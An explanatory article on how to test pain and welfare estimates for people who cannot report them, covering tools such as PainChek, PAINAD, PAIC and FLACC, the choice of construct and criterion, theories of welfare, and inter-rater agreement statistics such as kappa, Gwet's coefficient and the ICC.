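# Checking inferences about the welfare of people who cannot report it

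## The problem: an estimate of welfare with no answer to check it against

Value inference means estimating what is good for someone, or what they want, from behaviour, records, bodily signals or other people's descriptions. Nurses, doctors and relatives do it every day for people who cannot speak for themselves, such as newborns, people with advanced dementia and sedated patients. Software has begun to do some of it too. Much of our knowledge about testing these estimates comes from one area of medicine, the measurement of pain in patients who cannot report it.

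Suppose an 86-year-old woman in a nursing home can no longer speak because of dementia. While she sits in a chair, a care assistant points a tablet at her face for three seconds, and an app called PainChek checks the image for nine facial movements associated with pain. It detects two. The assistant then works through 33 other signs on the screen, covering her voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body, and ticks two. Each sign counts one point, so she scores 4 out of 42. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025) lists scores from 0 to 6 as no pain, so she gets no painkiller.

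She may well be comfortable, or her hip may hurt without her face showing it any more. The assistant cannot tell which, because she cannot say. The FDA (2025), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, has authorised the adult version of the app for non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia. Its order lists the risks, including falsely low scores that leave pain untreated, and does not allow the app to be used as a stand-alone diagnostic tool. It also requires makers of such software to show accuracy against "a relevant clinical reference standard", but it does not name one, and it is hard to think what that standard would be for this woman.

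### Who cannot report

Nursing guidance tends to group these patients by population. *Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self-Report* (2019) has separate recommendations for several groups, including neonates, toddlers and young children, and people with intellectual disabilities. For someone testing a tool, what has happened to the person's ability to report matters more.

Some people have lost the ability to report how they feel. Dementia can cause this, as can a stroke that destroys speech, or a breathing tube and a sedative, though perhaps only for a week. These people once described their own pain, and others at an earlier stage of the same illness still can, so a tester has some reports to start from. But the illness that took away their speech may also have changed the visible signs of pain. Tagliafico, Maizza and colleagues (2024), in *Pain in non-communicative older adults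 beyond dementia*, report that Parkinson's disease impairs the expression of pain through the face as well as through words, which matters a good deal if the instrument is a face scanner.

Newborns and many people with severe intellectual disabilities have never been able to report how they feel, so they have left no earlier testimony. Their only link to people who can describe pain is similarity in behaviour, bodily responses and brain activity. Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015), in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, scanned newborns' brains to look for such similarity, but still called inferences about the subjective experience of pain "highly speculative", whatever kind of evidence they rest on.

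Toddlers, patients with delirium and many people in the middle stages of dementia do answer, but their answers are hard to trust. This group is larger than the phrase "unable to self-report" suggests. In *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument* (van der Steen, Westzaan and colleagues, 2021), 197 of 238 Dutch nursing-home residents with dementia could say whether they were in pain. The paper cites earlier studies of hospital patients with severe dementia, including one in which 61% could complete at least one of three self-report scales and another in which only one in 17 could complete two or more. Part of that gap must come from the second study's stricter threshold. The tester therefore partly decides who counts as unable to answer, and a tester who dismisses a usable report loses the best evidence available.

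### A state or a preference

An observer may be inferring either of two different things about such a person: her present state (whether she is in pain or distressed) or her preference (what she would choose if she could).

The woman in the chair might be in pain and still prefer less morphine so that she has a clear head when her daughter visits. Another resident might be comfortable on a feeding tube that he would have refused. Even an accurate pain score does not show what the person would want done about the pain. The evidence also differs, because pain may leave no trace by the next day, while an advance directive may record a preference or a relative may remember a conversation about it. But the person may have changed their mind since, or never have considered the choice that has now come up.

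### Scoring one person on PAINAD

An observational pain scale is a checklist on which an observer scores visible signs, such as grimacing, to estimate pain. PAINAD (Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia) is one of the best known for dementia. Warden, Hurley and Volicer (2003), in *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD)*, developed it at a Veterans Administration hospital in Massachusetts because existing research scales took too long to learn or were awkward to score. In their study, the observer watched for five minutes and scored each of five items 0, 1 or 2. The last column shows how the woman in the chair might score.

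| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Normal | Occasionally laboured, or a short spell of rapid deep breaths | Noisy and laboured, a long spell of rapid breathing, or waxing and waning with pauses | 0 (normal) |
| Negative vocalisation | None | An occasional moan, or quiet disapproving speech | Repeated calling out, loud moaning, crying | 1 (one moan) |
| Facial expression | Smiling or blank | Sad, frightened or frowning | Grimacing | 1 (frown) |
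| Body language | Relaxed | Tense, pacing or fidgeting | Rigid, fists clenched, knees drawn up, pushing away or hitting | 0 (relaxed) |
| Consolability | Needs no consoling | Voice or touch distracts or reassures her | Nothing consoles her | 1 (settles when spoken to) |

Her total is 3 out of 10, above the usual threshold of 2. *Which score most likely represents pain on the observational PAINAD pain scale* (2012) recommends treating a score of 2 or more as probable pain and trying pain treatment, and staying attentive at a score of 1. The clinicians in the 2026 hospital study *Pain as an underrecognized geriatric syndrome in hospitalized older adults* interpreted these scores in much the same way.

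So the app puts her in the no-pain band and PAINAD puts her above its threshold, in the same chair on the same afternoon. Such a disagreement is plausible. When Sampson and colleagues used both tools on hospital patients at rest, PainChek's result was "none" in 103 of 120 ratings, while PAINAD scores reached the threshold in 25 of 63 patients.

The item table also shows how PAINAD can overestimate or underestimate pain. A resident who is afraid of the hoist, and who looks frightened (1) and pushes the assistant away (2), scores 3 even without pain. Warden and colleagues tell users to rule out such causes, but add that pain may aggravate some of them, so an observer cannot simply subtract the points for fear. A blank face scores 0, the same as a smile, so if illness has stiffened someone's face, that item will tend to indicate comfort whatever the person feels.

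### The terms, and the missing criterion

A score's construct is the quantity it should measure, here pain. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent scorings agree. If two nurses watch the woman together and both give her a 3, that is good inter-rater reliability. Validity is whether the score reflects the construct. Reliability does not establish validity, because two nurses can both give a frightened man a 5 and both be wrong about his pain.

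To count errors, a tester needs a criterion, a measure that people trust enough to treat as correct when testing another measure. Sensitivity is then the share of true cases the test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly clears. Lowering the threshold for a positive result generally raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A nurse screening a ward will usually accept that trade because a needless second look does less harm than missed pain, but a researcher comparing two drugs may not.

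Many medical tests can easily be checked against an accepted criterion. The maker of a home glucose meter, for example, can send the same blood to a laboratory. For pain, the accepted criterion is self-report, the person's own statement of what they feel. Sampson and colleagues call it the gold standard, and the *ASPMN 2024 Position Statement* (Herr, Anderson and Arbour), written for American pain nurses, states that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists. But clinicians built scales such as PAINAD for people who cannot report their pain, so nobody can directly count the scales' errors in the patients who need them.

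Any sensitivity figure for people who cannot report therefore relies on a substitute for their own report. *Diagnosing Pain in Individuals with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* describes a scale that reached a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.77 in 71 children with severe disabilities, whose care-providers observed them during painful and non-painful periods. But if the adults around a child decided which periods were painful, these figures measure how well the scale detects the pain those adults recognise. If the adults and the scale both regularly missed some kind of pain, the sensitivity figure would not fall.

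The Dutch study shows how much the choice of criterion matters. Van der Steen and colleagues tested a 15-item scale, PAIC15, against three criteria. These are the counts from the first assessment, with a score of 3 or more treated as pain.

| Criterion | In pain, and flagged | Sensitivity | Not in pain, and cleared | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident's own report | 33 of 48 | 0.69 | 73 of 149 | 0.49 |
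| PAINAD score of 2 or more | 61 of 67 | 0.91 | 94 of 171 | 0.55 |
| Observer's overall estimate | 47 of 55 | 0.85 | 91 of 182 | 0.50 |

PAIC15 misses very little when checked against PAINAD, but it does only slightly better than chance when checked against the residents' own reports. Flagging residents at random, at the same overall rate, would have caught about 27 of the 48 and cleared about 67 of the 149. PAIC15 has a correlation of 0.72 with PAINAD and 0.09 with self-reported pain intensity. Some of the agreement with PAINAD is to be expected, since the two checklists share items and observers filled them in one after the other.

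PAIC15 may not be at fault. These residents had dementia, so their own answers may be the less accurate side of the comparison. But their answers were not just noise. Self-reported pain correlated 0.47 across two assessments about two months apart, not far below PAINAD (0.55) or PAIC15 (0.57). The residents and the observers therefore really did disagree, and reanalyzing the same data would not show which of them was closer to the pain the residents felt.

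### Why clinicians built the scales anyway

Clinicians who went without an estimate sometimes left pain undertreated. As late as the 1980s, many performed invasive procedures on newborns without adequate pain relief. The review *Fetal Pain* reports that they cited the risks of opiates and had no evidence that newborns were insensitive to pain. Goksan and colleagues describe routine surgery in that decade in which infants were given drugs that blocked their muscles but not adequate analgesia, so they could not even struggle. In 1987, Anand and Hickey helped establish that newborns mount substantial stress responses to such procedures, and that adequate anaesthesia was associated with fewer complications and deaths. Publicity also mattered. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) gives equal credit to Jill Lawson, who made it known that her premature son had undergone open-heart surgery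 without anaesthesia. There is similar but less stark evidence of undertreatment in dementia. *Pain Assessment of Elderly Patients with Cognitive Impairment in the Emergency Department* cites an Australian study in which cognitively impaired patients with a broken long bone waited an average of 149 minutes for pain relief, compared with 72 for other patients. *Drug-based pain management for people with dementia after hip or pelvic fractures* covers an Israeli hospital study in which patients with dementia received 53% of the opioid dose given to cognitively intact patients, though an American study in the same review found no difference.

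The evidence that the scales fix this is mixed. Tagliafico and colleagues cite several articles in which observational scales improved the recognition and drug treatment of pain, but also one clinical trial in severe dementia in which using them did not lead staff to give more painkillers.

Software now makes the same kinds of inference. *Beyond the Pain Scale* (Cole, 2026) reports on a facial pain detector, like PainChek, in development at the University of Virginia. Its developer hopes to help groups including infants, people with dementia and intubated patients. Preference predictors are statistical or AI systems that predict which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. A machine may well be more consistent than a tired nurse, but it does not supply the missing criterion. A face detector learns from faces whose labels come either from people who could report or from observers'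 judgement, so more data of that sort makes it better at reproducing those labels.

With no criterion to check against, testers have to combine several weaker checks, and the order matters. They first define the quantity, because pain scores and general distress scores go wrong in different ways. Next they check agreement between raters and between tools, since a result that changes with the rater or the tool can't support further conclusions. They can then find some faults by examining the scores alone. After that they need outside evidence from similar people who can report, and from events that ought to hurt, treatments that ought to help, and brain activity. Families, carers and clinicians often answer in the person's place, so testers have to measure how much their answers differ from the person's own. Inferred preferences need separate checks, which involve offering the person choices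 and testing how well surrogates (the people who decide on a patient's behalf) and predictors match what people actually choose. Finally, testers decide which uses the evidence permits. Withholding a painkiller because of a score requires much stronger evidence than prompting a nurse to take a second look.

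## Defining what the score is supposed to measure

The two nurses who gave a frightened man a 5 were wrong if the score was meant to measure pain, but they may have been right if it was meant to measure distress. Nobody can count a scale's errors until someone has written down what the score is meant to measure, in which people, and for what decision.

The FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), a final guidance for companies choosing outcome measures for clinical trials, names both halves of that definition. The concept of interest is the specific thing the score measures. The context of use covers the patients, the purpose of the score, where and how staff collect it, and who does the rating. A measure is "fit-for-purpose" when enough evidence supports interpreting its score as the concept of interest in that context, so a scale that is fit for one use may not be fit for another.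 The guidance is not binding and concerns trials, but both terms apply equally well to a bedside tool.

PainChek's context of use depends on the country. The FDA order limits the adult app to nursing-home residents with dementia and lists the professions that may use it, from doctors to certified nursing assistants. *Approval under section 42DF for use of restricted representations by PainChek Ltd* (2025), from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), lets the company advertise the app to carers as well as professionals, for other healthcare settings, and for people with "other communication disorders" besides dementia. A man who has lost his speech to a stroke but has no dementia fits the Australian wording but not the American. Results from residents with dementia may not hold for him, because a stroke can also paralyse half the face. PainChek's instructions rule out automated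 facial analysis for some patients, and the FDA requires the label to name groups in whom the device may not perform as expected.

### Recording behaviour instead of asking a proxy

The FDA guidance uses pain intensity as an example. Teenagers can rate their own pain, so a trial can measure it. Children of two or under cannot do so reliably, and the FDA concludes that their pain intensity cannot be assessed directly. The concept of interest may then have to change from pain intensity to observable pain behaviour, which a parent or another carer records.

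An observer report is another person's record of what a child visibly did, such as how often a parent saw the child holding their stomach in the last hour. A proxy report is another person's answer about the child's experience, given as if they were the child, such as how severe the child's pain has been since waking. The FDA discourages proxy reports even for patients who cannot answer, and recommends observer reports instead. It puts reports by nurses and doctors in a separate category, where it allows clinical judgement.

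The FDA reasons that only the patient has access to a feeling such as pain or itch. A parent who rates a child's pain has to infer it, and the rating does not show how. Two parents who see the same behaviour might answer 3 and 7 because one of them thinks the child exaggerates, and nobody could tell which is right. If the parents instead count how often the child holds their stomach, a researcher can check the count against a video. The researchers still have to infer pain from the count, but they do so openly, once for the whole trial, and can test the inference. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company counts the visible effects of a symptom in children aged two to five, after first doing research to show that the count is informative about the symptom.

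This approach has two drawbacks. First, the trial now measures behaviour. A drug that makes a child drowsy could reduce stomach-holding without reducing pain, and the newborns who had surgery under muscle-blocking drugs in the 1980s would have scored zero on any count of movements. Second, a fixed list leaves out what a relative knows about the particular child. Shaban (2026), in *Pain assessment in non-verbal children with neurocognitive impairment*, describes parents who said that a lack of behaviour, such as less expression or interaction, was a key sign of their child's pain. Those children would be scored as comfortable on a list of grimaces and cries. Relatives' ratings have biases, but following the FDA's advice removes their knowledge along with the bias unless someone turns that knowledge into an item, such as "quieter than usual for her".

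It is also hard to keep inference out of an observer's checklist. PAINAD gives a point for a face that looks sad or frightened, which the observer can only judge by interpreting the expression.

### Pain or distress

FLACC is a checklist for children that scores each of five items from 0 to 2: face, legs, activity, cry and consolability. Pizzinato, Liguoro and colleagues (2022) report in *Detection and assessment of postoperative pain in children with cognitive impairment* that it was developed for healthy children aged two months to seven years, for use just after surgery. They describe it as measuring both pain and psychological distress.

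Researchers now also use the score during procedures, when a child may be frightened, held down and in pain at once, and they disagree about what to call the result. In *Behavioral Strategies to Minimize Procedural Distress During In-Office Pediatric Tympanostomy Tube Placement*, a study of children receiving ear tubes while awake, the score measures behavioural distress. In *Lignocaine/phenylephrine nasal spray vs. placebo for the pain and distress*, a trial protocol on feeding tubes passed through the nose, it is the pain rating. A case series on bowel obstruction, *Pain-related distress in children undergoing air enema reduction for ileocolic intussusception*, combines the two in its title.

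The table gives the signs that earn points on FLACC and some ways a child who is not in pain could produce them.

| Item | Signs that score | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Frown, quivering chin, clenched jaw | Fear of the procedure, or hunger in a baby about to cry |
| Legs | Restless, kicking or drawn up | Struggling against a adult's grip, or hunger |
| Activity | Squirming, arching, rigid | Being held down, or stiffening with fear |
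| Cry | Whimpering, steady crying, screaming | Fear, hunger or restraint |
| Consolability | Needs comforting, or will not settle | Hunger until fed, restraint until released, or fear |

The last row contains a clue that FLACC does not use. FLACC records how hard the baby was to settle, but not what worked. If a feed settles the baby, hunger was probably part of the trouble, although feeding can also soothe a baby in pain.

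Clinicians are aware of the problem. In *Oral morphine versus transmucosal diamorphine for breakthrough pain in children*, Harrop, Liossi and colleagues (2021) asked a panel of British palliative-care doctors and parents to choose measures for a planned trial. Participants said that behavioural scales are not specific to pain, so staff end up rating distress. FLACC, a behavioural scale, still received eight first-preference votes, and no other option received more than one. *Effectiveness of medical hypnosis for pain reduction and faster wound healing* describes a trial for children with burns whose planners kept FLACC for procedural pain because they saw no acceptable alternative, even though a systematic review had withdrawn its recommendation for that use.

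A tester can reduce the confusion by scoring the child twice. Under the feeding-tube protocol, staff score the child once in position, before anyone inserts the tube, and again during insertion. If a child scores 5 in position and 8 during insertion, the first 5 points cannot be pain from the tube. The other 3 might be, but fear may also rise as the tube arrives. A child who already scores 9 in position has almost no room to score higher. A tester can also remove the vaguest items. Shaban describes a checklist for children with cognitive impairment whose postoperative version omits eating and sleeping items because they could raise false alarms. Without them, the checklist will miss some children whose pain shows mainly in lost sleep or appetite.

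Often the simplest remedy is to call the score a distress score. This works for a nurse who wants to know whether a child needs help, since a child who is terrified rather than in pain needs help too. But a painkiller trial needs a measure of pain specifically, because a sedative could lower a distress score just as well without relieving pain.

### How items get onto a scale

The same confusion arises in dementia. *Reducing Barriers for Best Practice in People Living with Dementia* reports that pain behaviour is hard to tell from fear, annoyance or hunger. Choosing better items is one way to reduce the confusion. The Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition scale (PAIC) started with 36 items, which its developers cut to 15 and then to 6.

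| | Kept in the 6-item form | Dropped between 15 and 6 | Dropped between 36 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Frowning, raising upper lip | Narrowing eyes, opening mouth, looking tense | Pained expression, closing eyes, tightened lips, clenched teeth, empty gaze, seeming disinterested, pale face, teary eyes, looking sad, looking frightened |
| Body | Freezing, guarding | Resisting care, rubbing, restlessness | Curling up, clenching hands, pushing, limping, pacing |
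| Voice | Pain-related words, groaning | Shouting, mumbling, complaining | Offensive words, repeating words, screaming, crying, gasping, sighing |

In *An international road map to improve pain assessment*, Corbett, Achterberg and colleagues (2014) made the first version of the scale by pooling the items of 12 existing scales. An expert panel then selected from the items found in at least two of them. The panel left out changes in relationships, daily routines and mental state, partly because problems such as poor appetite and insomnia come with dementia itself. van der Steen and colleagues add that an observer can see the remaining signs directly, while the excluded ones appear only over time. But Corbett and colleagues also write that chronic pain tends to show indirectly, through reduced movement or apathy. Leaving those changes out therefore biases the scale towards pain that is visible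 during a short observation, and anyone who uses it should report this bias.

An item's popularity among existing scales is weak evidence for it, since scale developers may borrow from one another. Corbett and colleagues used popularity as a starting point and left the decisions to later testing. Kunz, de Waal and colleagues (2020), in *The Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition scale (PAIC15)*, tested the items in experimental and clinical pain studies in several European countries and kept 15. Crying had appeared in 10 of the 12 original scales, and looking sad and looking frightened in 6 each, but they dropped all three. This should also make the scale less sensitive to grief and fear.

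The evidence for the last cut is thinner. In *Development and Validation of a Short Version (PAIC6)*, Schreiber, Kunz and colleagues (2025) wanted a form that busy nurses could finish in about two minutes instead of five. They used one nurse's ratings of 59 people in Berlin during activities such as getting up, walking and dressing. First they dropped five items that rarely or never occurred, including resisting care, shouting and restlessness. Then they fitted a statistical model that treats every item as an effect of one hidden quantity, and removed looking tense, which largely duplicated other items, and groaning, which fitted badly. A panel of six experts put groaning back as essential and voted for the final six items.

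Of those 59 people, 40 had no more than mild cognitive decline. Corbett and colleagues report that behavioural symptoms such as agitation and aggression are most common in severe dementia, so shouting and resisting care may have been rare in the Berlin group because most of its members had mild decline at most. All six experts voted for pain-related words, such as "ouch", but the woman in the chair can no longer say them, so one of her six items will always be 0, even when she is in pain.

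Schreiber and colleagues then checked the short form on 250 Dutch nursing-home residents, most of whom had severe or very severe dementia. Its correlation with the 15-item form was 0.83 in their results (0.87 in the abstract), but part of that correlation is automatic because they took the six scores from ratings on the longer form. The short form's correlation with PAINAD was 0.60, compared with 0.76 for the 15-item form. They based their proposed cut-off on the fact that it classed 51% of the residents as in pain, in line with published estimates of 46% to 56%. A survey that uses this cut-off is therefore not independent evidence of how common pain is.

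Automated tools tend to inherit such choices. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (Smrke, Milošič and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the signs that AI monitoring might use. Of its 34 studies, 29 recorded these signs only by human observation.

### Welfare is wider than pain

Some tools are meant to measure quality of life or welfare as a whole. A man with advanced dementia who was a strict vegetarian for fifty years might now eat sausages with obvious pleasure, sleep well, and no longer recognise his son. Whether he is doing well depends on what welfare is, and philosophers commonly distinguish three views.

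On the first view, welfare is felt experience. The sausages are good for him because he enjoys them, and his vegetarian past matters only if it still makes him uncomfortable. The evidence to collect is whatever shows how he feels, such as his expression, his calm, and signs of pain or boredom.

If welfare is instead the satisfaction of desire, the tester needs to know what the man wants. The evidence includes what he reaches for or pushes away, as well as old letters and conversations. Anyone who defines welfare this way must also specify which desires count. The man wants the sausages now, but eating them would go against his lifelong desires, so two honest testers could give the same lunch opposite scores.

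On a third view, some things are good for a person whether or not he enjoys or wants them. Lists of these goods differ but often include close relationships, freedom and knowledge. Much of the evidence is then in care records, such as how often people visit him, how many hours he spends outdoors and whether staff restrain him. Not recognising his son counts as a loss even if it never upsets him. These facts are easier to establish than feelings, but the tester has to defend the choice of goods on the list.

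The choice also affects how to build the score. The FDA guidance distinguishes items that are effects of a single underlying state from items that together make up the thing measured. If welfare is a felt state, smiling and calm are effects of it and should tend to rise and fall together, so an item that doesn't follow the others is suspect. On the list view, visits and freedom of movement are parts of welfare and need not be correlated. Removing items on statistical grounds, as Schreiber and colleagues did, would then be a mistake, because an item that fits badly with the rest may still be part of a good life.

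### Earlier wishes and present contentment

The conflict in the sausage example can also arise in life-and-death decisions. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed happy with her reading, painting and peanut-butter sandwiches. He asked readers to suppose that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own convictions. He argued that Margo's critical interests outlast her ability to think about them, so doctors should respect the document even though she enjoys her life.

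The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents often know little about what dementia will be like for them, and lose the chance to change their minds. She also doubted that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposed. She thought the patient who exists now, whose enjoyment is real, has the stronger claim.

Some evidence supports Dresser's point about prediction. Nix (2024), in *Operationalizing the Intolerable Suffering Criterion in Advance Requests*, cites findings that people without a colostomy, even those who used to have one, overestimate how bad it is to live with one. This does not refute Dworkin, because someone who refuses treatment on the grounds that a life with dementia conflicts with her convictions is not predicting how that life will feel.

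Nix writes about assisted dying in Canada, where the law requires suffering that is intolerable to the individual. An advance request could take effect when the person develops certain impairments, such as no longer recognising relatives, but that relies on the kind of forecast people get wrong. It could instead take effect when the person shows certain behaviours, such as repeated severe agitation. Nix objects that if suffering is intolerable only when the person judges it so, an observer cannot establish it from behaviour. An objective definition would remove that obstacle, though Nix leaves open whether adopting one is justified. The fact that such a definition would make suffering easier to measure is not evidence that it captures what the law is meant to protect.

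A tool that covers both earlier wishes and present contentment should report them separately. A single welfare score has to give each a weight, so whoever sets the weights decides the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser for every resident, probably without telling the family.

Someone who has never had capacity, such as a woman with a profound intellectual disability from birth, has no earlier competent wishes to weigh against how she is now. The evidence is what she turns towards, what she avoids and what calms her, and the people who know her may be the only ones who can interpret it. A list of objective goods can be applied without any report from her, but a list made with other adults in mind may include a job and living independently, and she would then score low despite enjoying her life.

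### A worked construct statement

A developer can write the whole definition in one paragraph before collecting any data. This example is for an imaginary camera app, with the same patients and setting as the FDA's order for PainChek but a narrower claim.

The score measures how much pain-related behaviour (frowning, raising the upper lip, freezing, guarding and groaning) a resident shows while a care worker helps them stand up, and for two minutes afterwards. A high score is a sign of possible pain at that moment. The score does not measure pain intensity, long-term pain, general distress, quality of life or what the resident would want. The app is for non-verbal nursing-home residents with moderate to severe dementia, and trained nurses and nursing assistants operate it. If a resident can answer a question about pain, staff should ask them instead of using the app. Staff should also not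 use it for residents with facial paralysis or Parkinson's disease, whose faces may not show pain. After a high score, a nurse examines the resident within the hour, considers whether fear, hunger or rough handling could have caused the behaviour, and decides on treatment. Nobody may withhold or reduce pain relief because of a low score.

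## Measuring agreement between raters and between tools

Once a developer has defined the score, the easiest test is to have two people score the same residents at the same time. Researchers summarise the results with several statistics, and the choice of statistic can make the same data look like a success or a failure.

### Five statistics

Suppose two nurses each sort residents into K categories, such as "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe". In the table below, A is the share of residents whom both nurses put in the same category. For each category, p is the share of residents the first nurse puts there, q is the share the second nurse puts there, and m is the average of p and q. Σ means the sum over all categories, and V is variance, a measure of spread.

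| Statistic | Formula | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | A | A first look at any set of categories |
| Cohen's kappa | (A − C) ÷ (1 − C), where C = Σ pq | Two raters, categories with no order |
| Weighted kappa | (A′ − C′) ÷ (1 − C′), where A′ and C′ include part credit for near misses | Two raters, ordered categories |
| Gwet's coefficient (AC1) | (A − G) ÷ (1 − G), where G = Σ m(1 − m) ÷ (K − 1) | Two or more raters, unordered categories, as a supplement to kappa |
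| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | V(residents) ÷ [V(residents) + V(raters) + V(leftover)] | Two or more raters, numerical scores |

Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. If two nurses each call 90% of residents comfortable without looking at them, they will both say "comfortable" for 81% and both say "pain" for 1%, and so agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

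Plain kappa counts a disagreement between "none" and "severe" the same as one between "none" and "mild". Weighted kappa gives partial credit, which shrinks as the ratings get further apart. With four levels and linear weights, two nurses' ratings get two-thirds credit if they are one level apart and one-third if they are two levels apart. Quadratic weights give more credit, eight-ninths and five-ninths. A tester should choose the weights before seeing the data and report them.

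Gwet's coefficient has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumed that raters guess on only some residents, picking either category with equal probability, and that they guessed little if the ratings are concentrated in one category. When nearly all residents are rated in one category, Gwet's estimate of chance agreement, G, is therefore small, while kappa's estimate, C, is large.

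The ICC is for numerical scores, such as PainChek's 0 to 42. Suppose the variance between residents is 8, the variance between raters is 1 and the leftover variance is 3. The ICC is then 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. But the ICC has several versions, and a published value is hard to interpret if the version isn't stated. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists four things that determine which version to use: whether the same raters score everyone, whether those raters represent a larger pool, whether users will rely on one rater or an average, and whether raters must match exactly or only rank people alike. If only the ranking matters, the variance between raters is left out and the ICC in the example is 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73. If raters must match exactly but the ward will average two nurses' scores, the rater and leftover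 variances are halved and the ICC is 8 ÷ 10, or 0.80.

The ICC also depends on how much the residents differ. If the same two nurses went to a ward where the variance between residents was 2, their ICC would fall from 0.67 to 0.33, even though they were scoring just as carefully.

Published reliability figures often lack the context needed to compare them. *Pain assessment tools in adults with communication disorders* (Sabater-Gárriz, Molina-Mula and colleagues, 2024) found that only 27 of 40 studies using observational scales reported any reliability result. It lists an ICC of 0.97 to 0.98 for one scale and agreement of 86% to 100% for another, and a nurse choosing between them can't tell from those figures which is more reliable.

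### The PainChek hospital study

Sampson and colleagues tested PainChek on 63 people with dementia, with an average age of 84, on six wards for older people in two London hospitals. Recruitment began in August 2019, stopped for the pandemic and resumed in 2022. Only one patient could give their own consent. According to the table of patients, 61% had moderate or severe dementia, but the figure in the abstract is 77%.

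Two researchers watched each patient at the same time and scored PainChek independently. They did this for 60 patients at rest and 48 after a movement, such as getting from bed to chair, for a total of 216 assessments. PainChek sorts total scores into none (0–6), mild (7–11), moderate (12–15) and severe (16 or more). In the results below, the comparison after movement includes 47 patients.

| | At rest | After movement |
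|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.3% | 70.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.150 | 0.420 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.764 | 0.643 |
| Correlation between total scores | 0.714 | 0.817 |
| ICC of total scores | 0.690 | 0.742 |

For patients at rest, agreement between the raters appears barely better than chance when measured by kappa, but good when measured by Gwet's coefficient. Both are calculated from the same 47 agreements among 60 patients, so the difference comes entirely from how each corrects for chance agreement.

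Of the 120 ratings at rest, 103 were "none" (a share of 0.858), 13 "mild" (0.108), 1 "moderate" (0.008) and 3 "severe" (0.025). Two independent raters with these shares would agree by chance 74.9% of the time, which is the sum of the squared shares. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the "none" category. Kappa uses each rater's own shares rather than the pooled ones, and the published kappa implies a chance agreement of 0.745, or about 44.7 of the 60 patients. The raters agreed on 47, which is 2.3 more than chance out of a possible 15.3 more, so kappa is 2.3 ÷ 15.3, or 0.15.

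For Gwet's coefficient, the sum of m(1 − m) over the four categories is 1 − 0.749, or 0.251. Dividing by K − 1, which is 3, gives a chance agreement of 0.084, or about five patients. Subtracting these leaves 42 agreements among 55 patients, so the coefficient is 0.764.

After movement, the raters agreed less often, on 70% of patients, yet kappa rose to 0.420. Only two-thirds of those ratings were "none", so the raters would have agreed on about half the patients by chance, and 70% was a better result relative to that.

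### Whether a low kappa is a false alarm

Statisticians call this pattern the kappa paradox. Sampson and colleagues reported Gwet's coefficient because sparse categories can make kappa misleading, and they described the raters' agreement as substantial. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) suggest that Gwet's coefficient might always be appropriate.

Suppose two nurses each correctly identify 90% of residents in pain and 90% of those who are comfortable, and their errors are independent. They will agree 82% of the time on any ward. But their kappa is 0.64 on a ward where half the residents are in pain and 0.25 on one where 5% are, even though they are equally skilled on both. The lower kappa is still meaningful. About two-thirds of each nurse's pain findings on the second ward are false alarms, so a colleague will often fail to confirm them.

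The example that Zec and colleagues use to defend Gwet's coefficient also shows that the coefficient can be high when raters can hardly tell which cases are the unusual ones. Three evaluators sorted 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Kappa was 0.042 and Gwet's coefficient was 0.881. One evaluator never chose "community", and the other two chose it four and six times. The published counts imply that those two chose it for the same trial only once.

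*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives an even starker case. If two raters each put 90% of people in one category and never agree on who belongs in the other, their raw agreement is 80%, the lowest possible with those shares. Kappa is −0.11, and Gwet's coefficient is 0.76. A nurse who flagged ten residents out of a hundred and a second nurse who flagged ten different ones would score almost the same as PainChek's raters did at rest.

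Vach and Gerke also object to applying Landis and Koch's verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, to Gwet's coefficient. Gwet's coefficient is usually higher than kappa, so the labels make the agreement sound better than it is. In the version of the labels that Sampson and colleagues print, a kappa of 0.150 is "none to slight".

Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more statistics, which should point in the same direction. Here the two coefficients point in different directions, and the counts are more informative than either. The 13 disagreements can account for at most 13 of the 103 "none" ratings, so at least 90 came in matching pairs. The raters therefore agreed on "none" for at least 45 patients, and on a particular level of pain for at most two. Both raters recorded some pain in only two to four patients. In another 9 to 13, one rater recorded pain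 and the other recorded none.

When one rater found no pain, the other agreed about 87% to 91% of the time, but when one found pain, the other found pain of any severity in only 24% to 47% of cases. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.088 to 0.388, so agreement could be modest or no better than chance. A larger study could settle this, and it would help readers most by including the full table of one rater's categories against the other's.

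### The number in the abstract

The abstract of the London study names Cohen's kappa as the measure of inter-rater reliability and then reports 0.714 at rest. In the results table, 0.714 is the correlation between the raters' total scores, and kappa is 0.150. Someone who reads only the abstract could therefore mistake the correlation for kappa.

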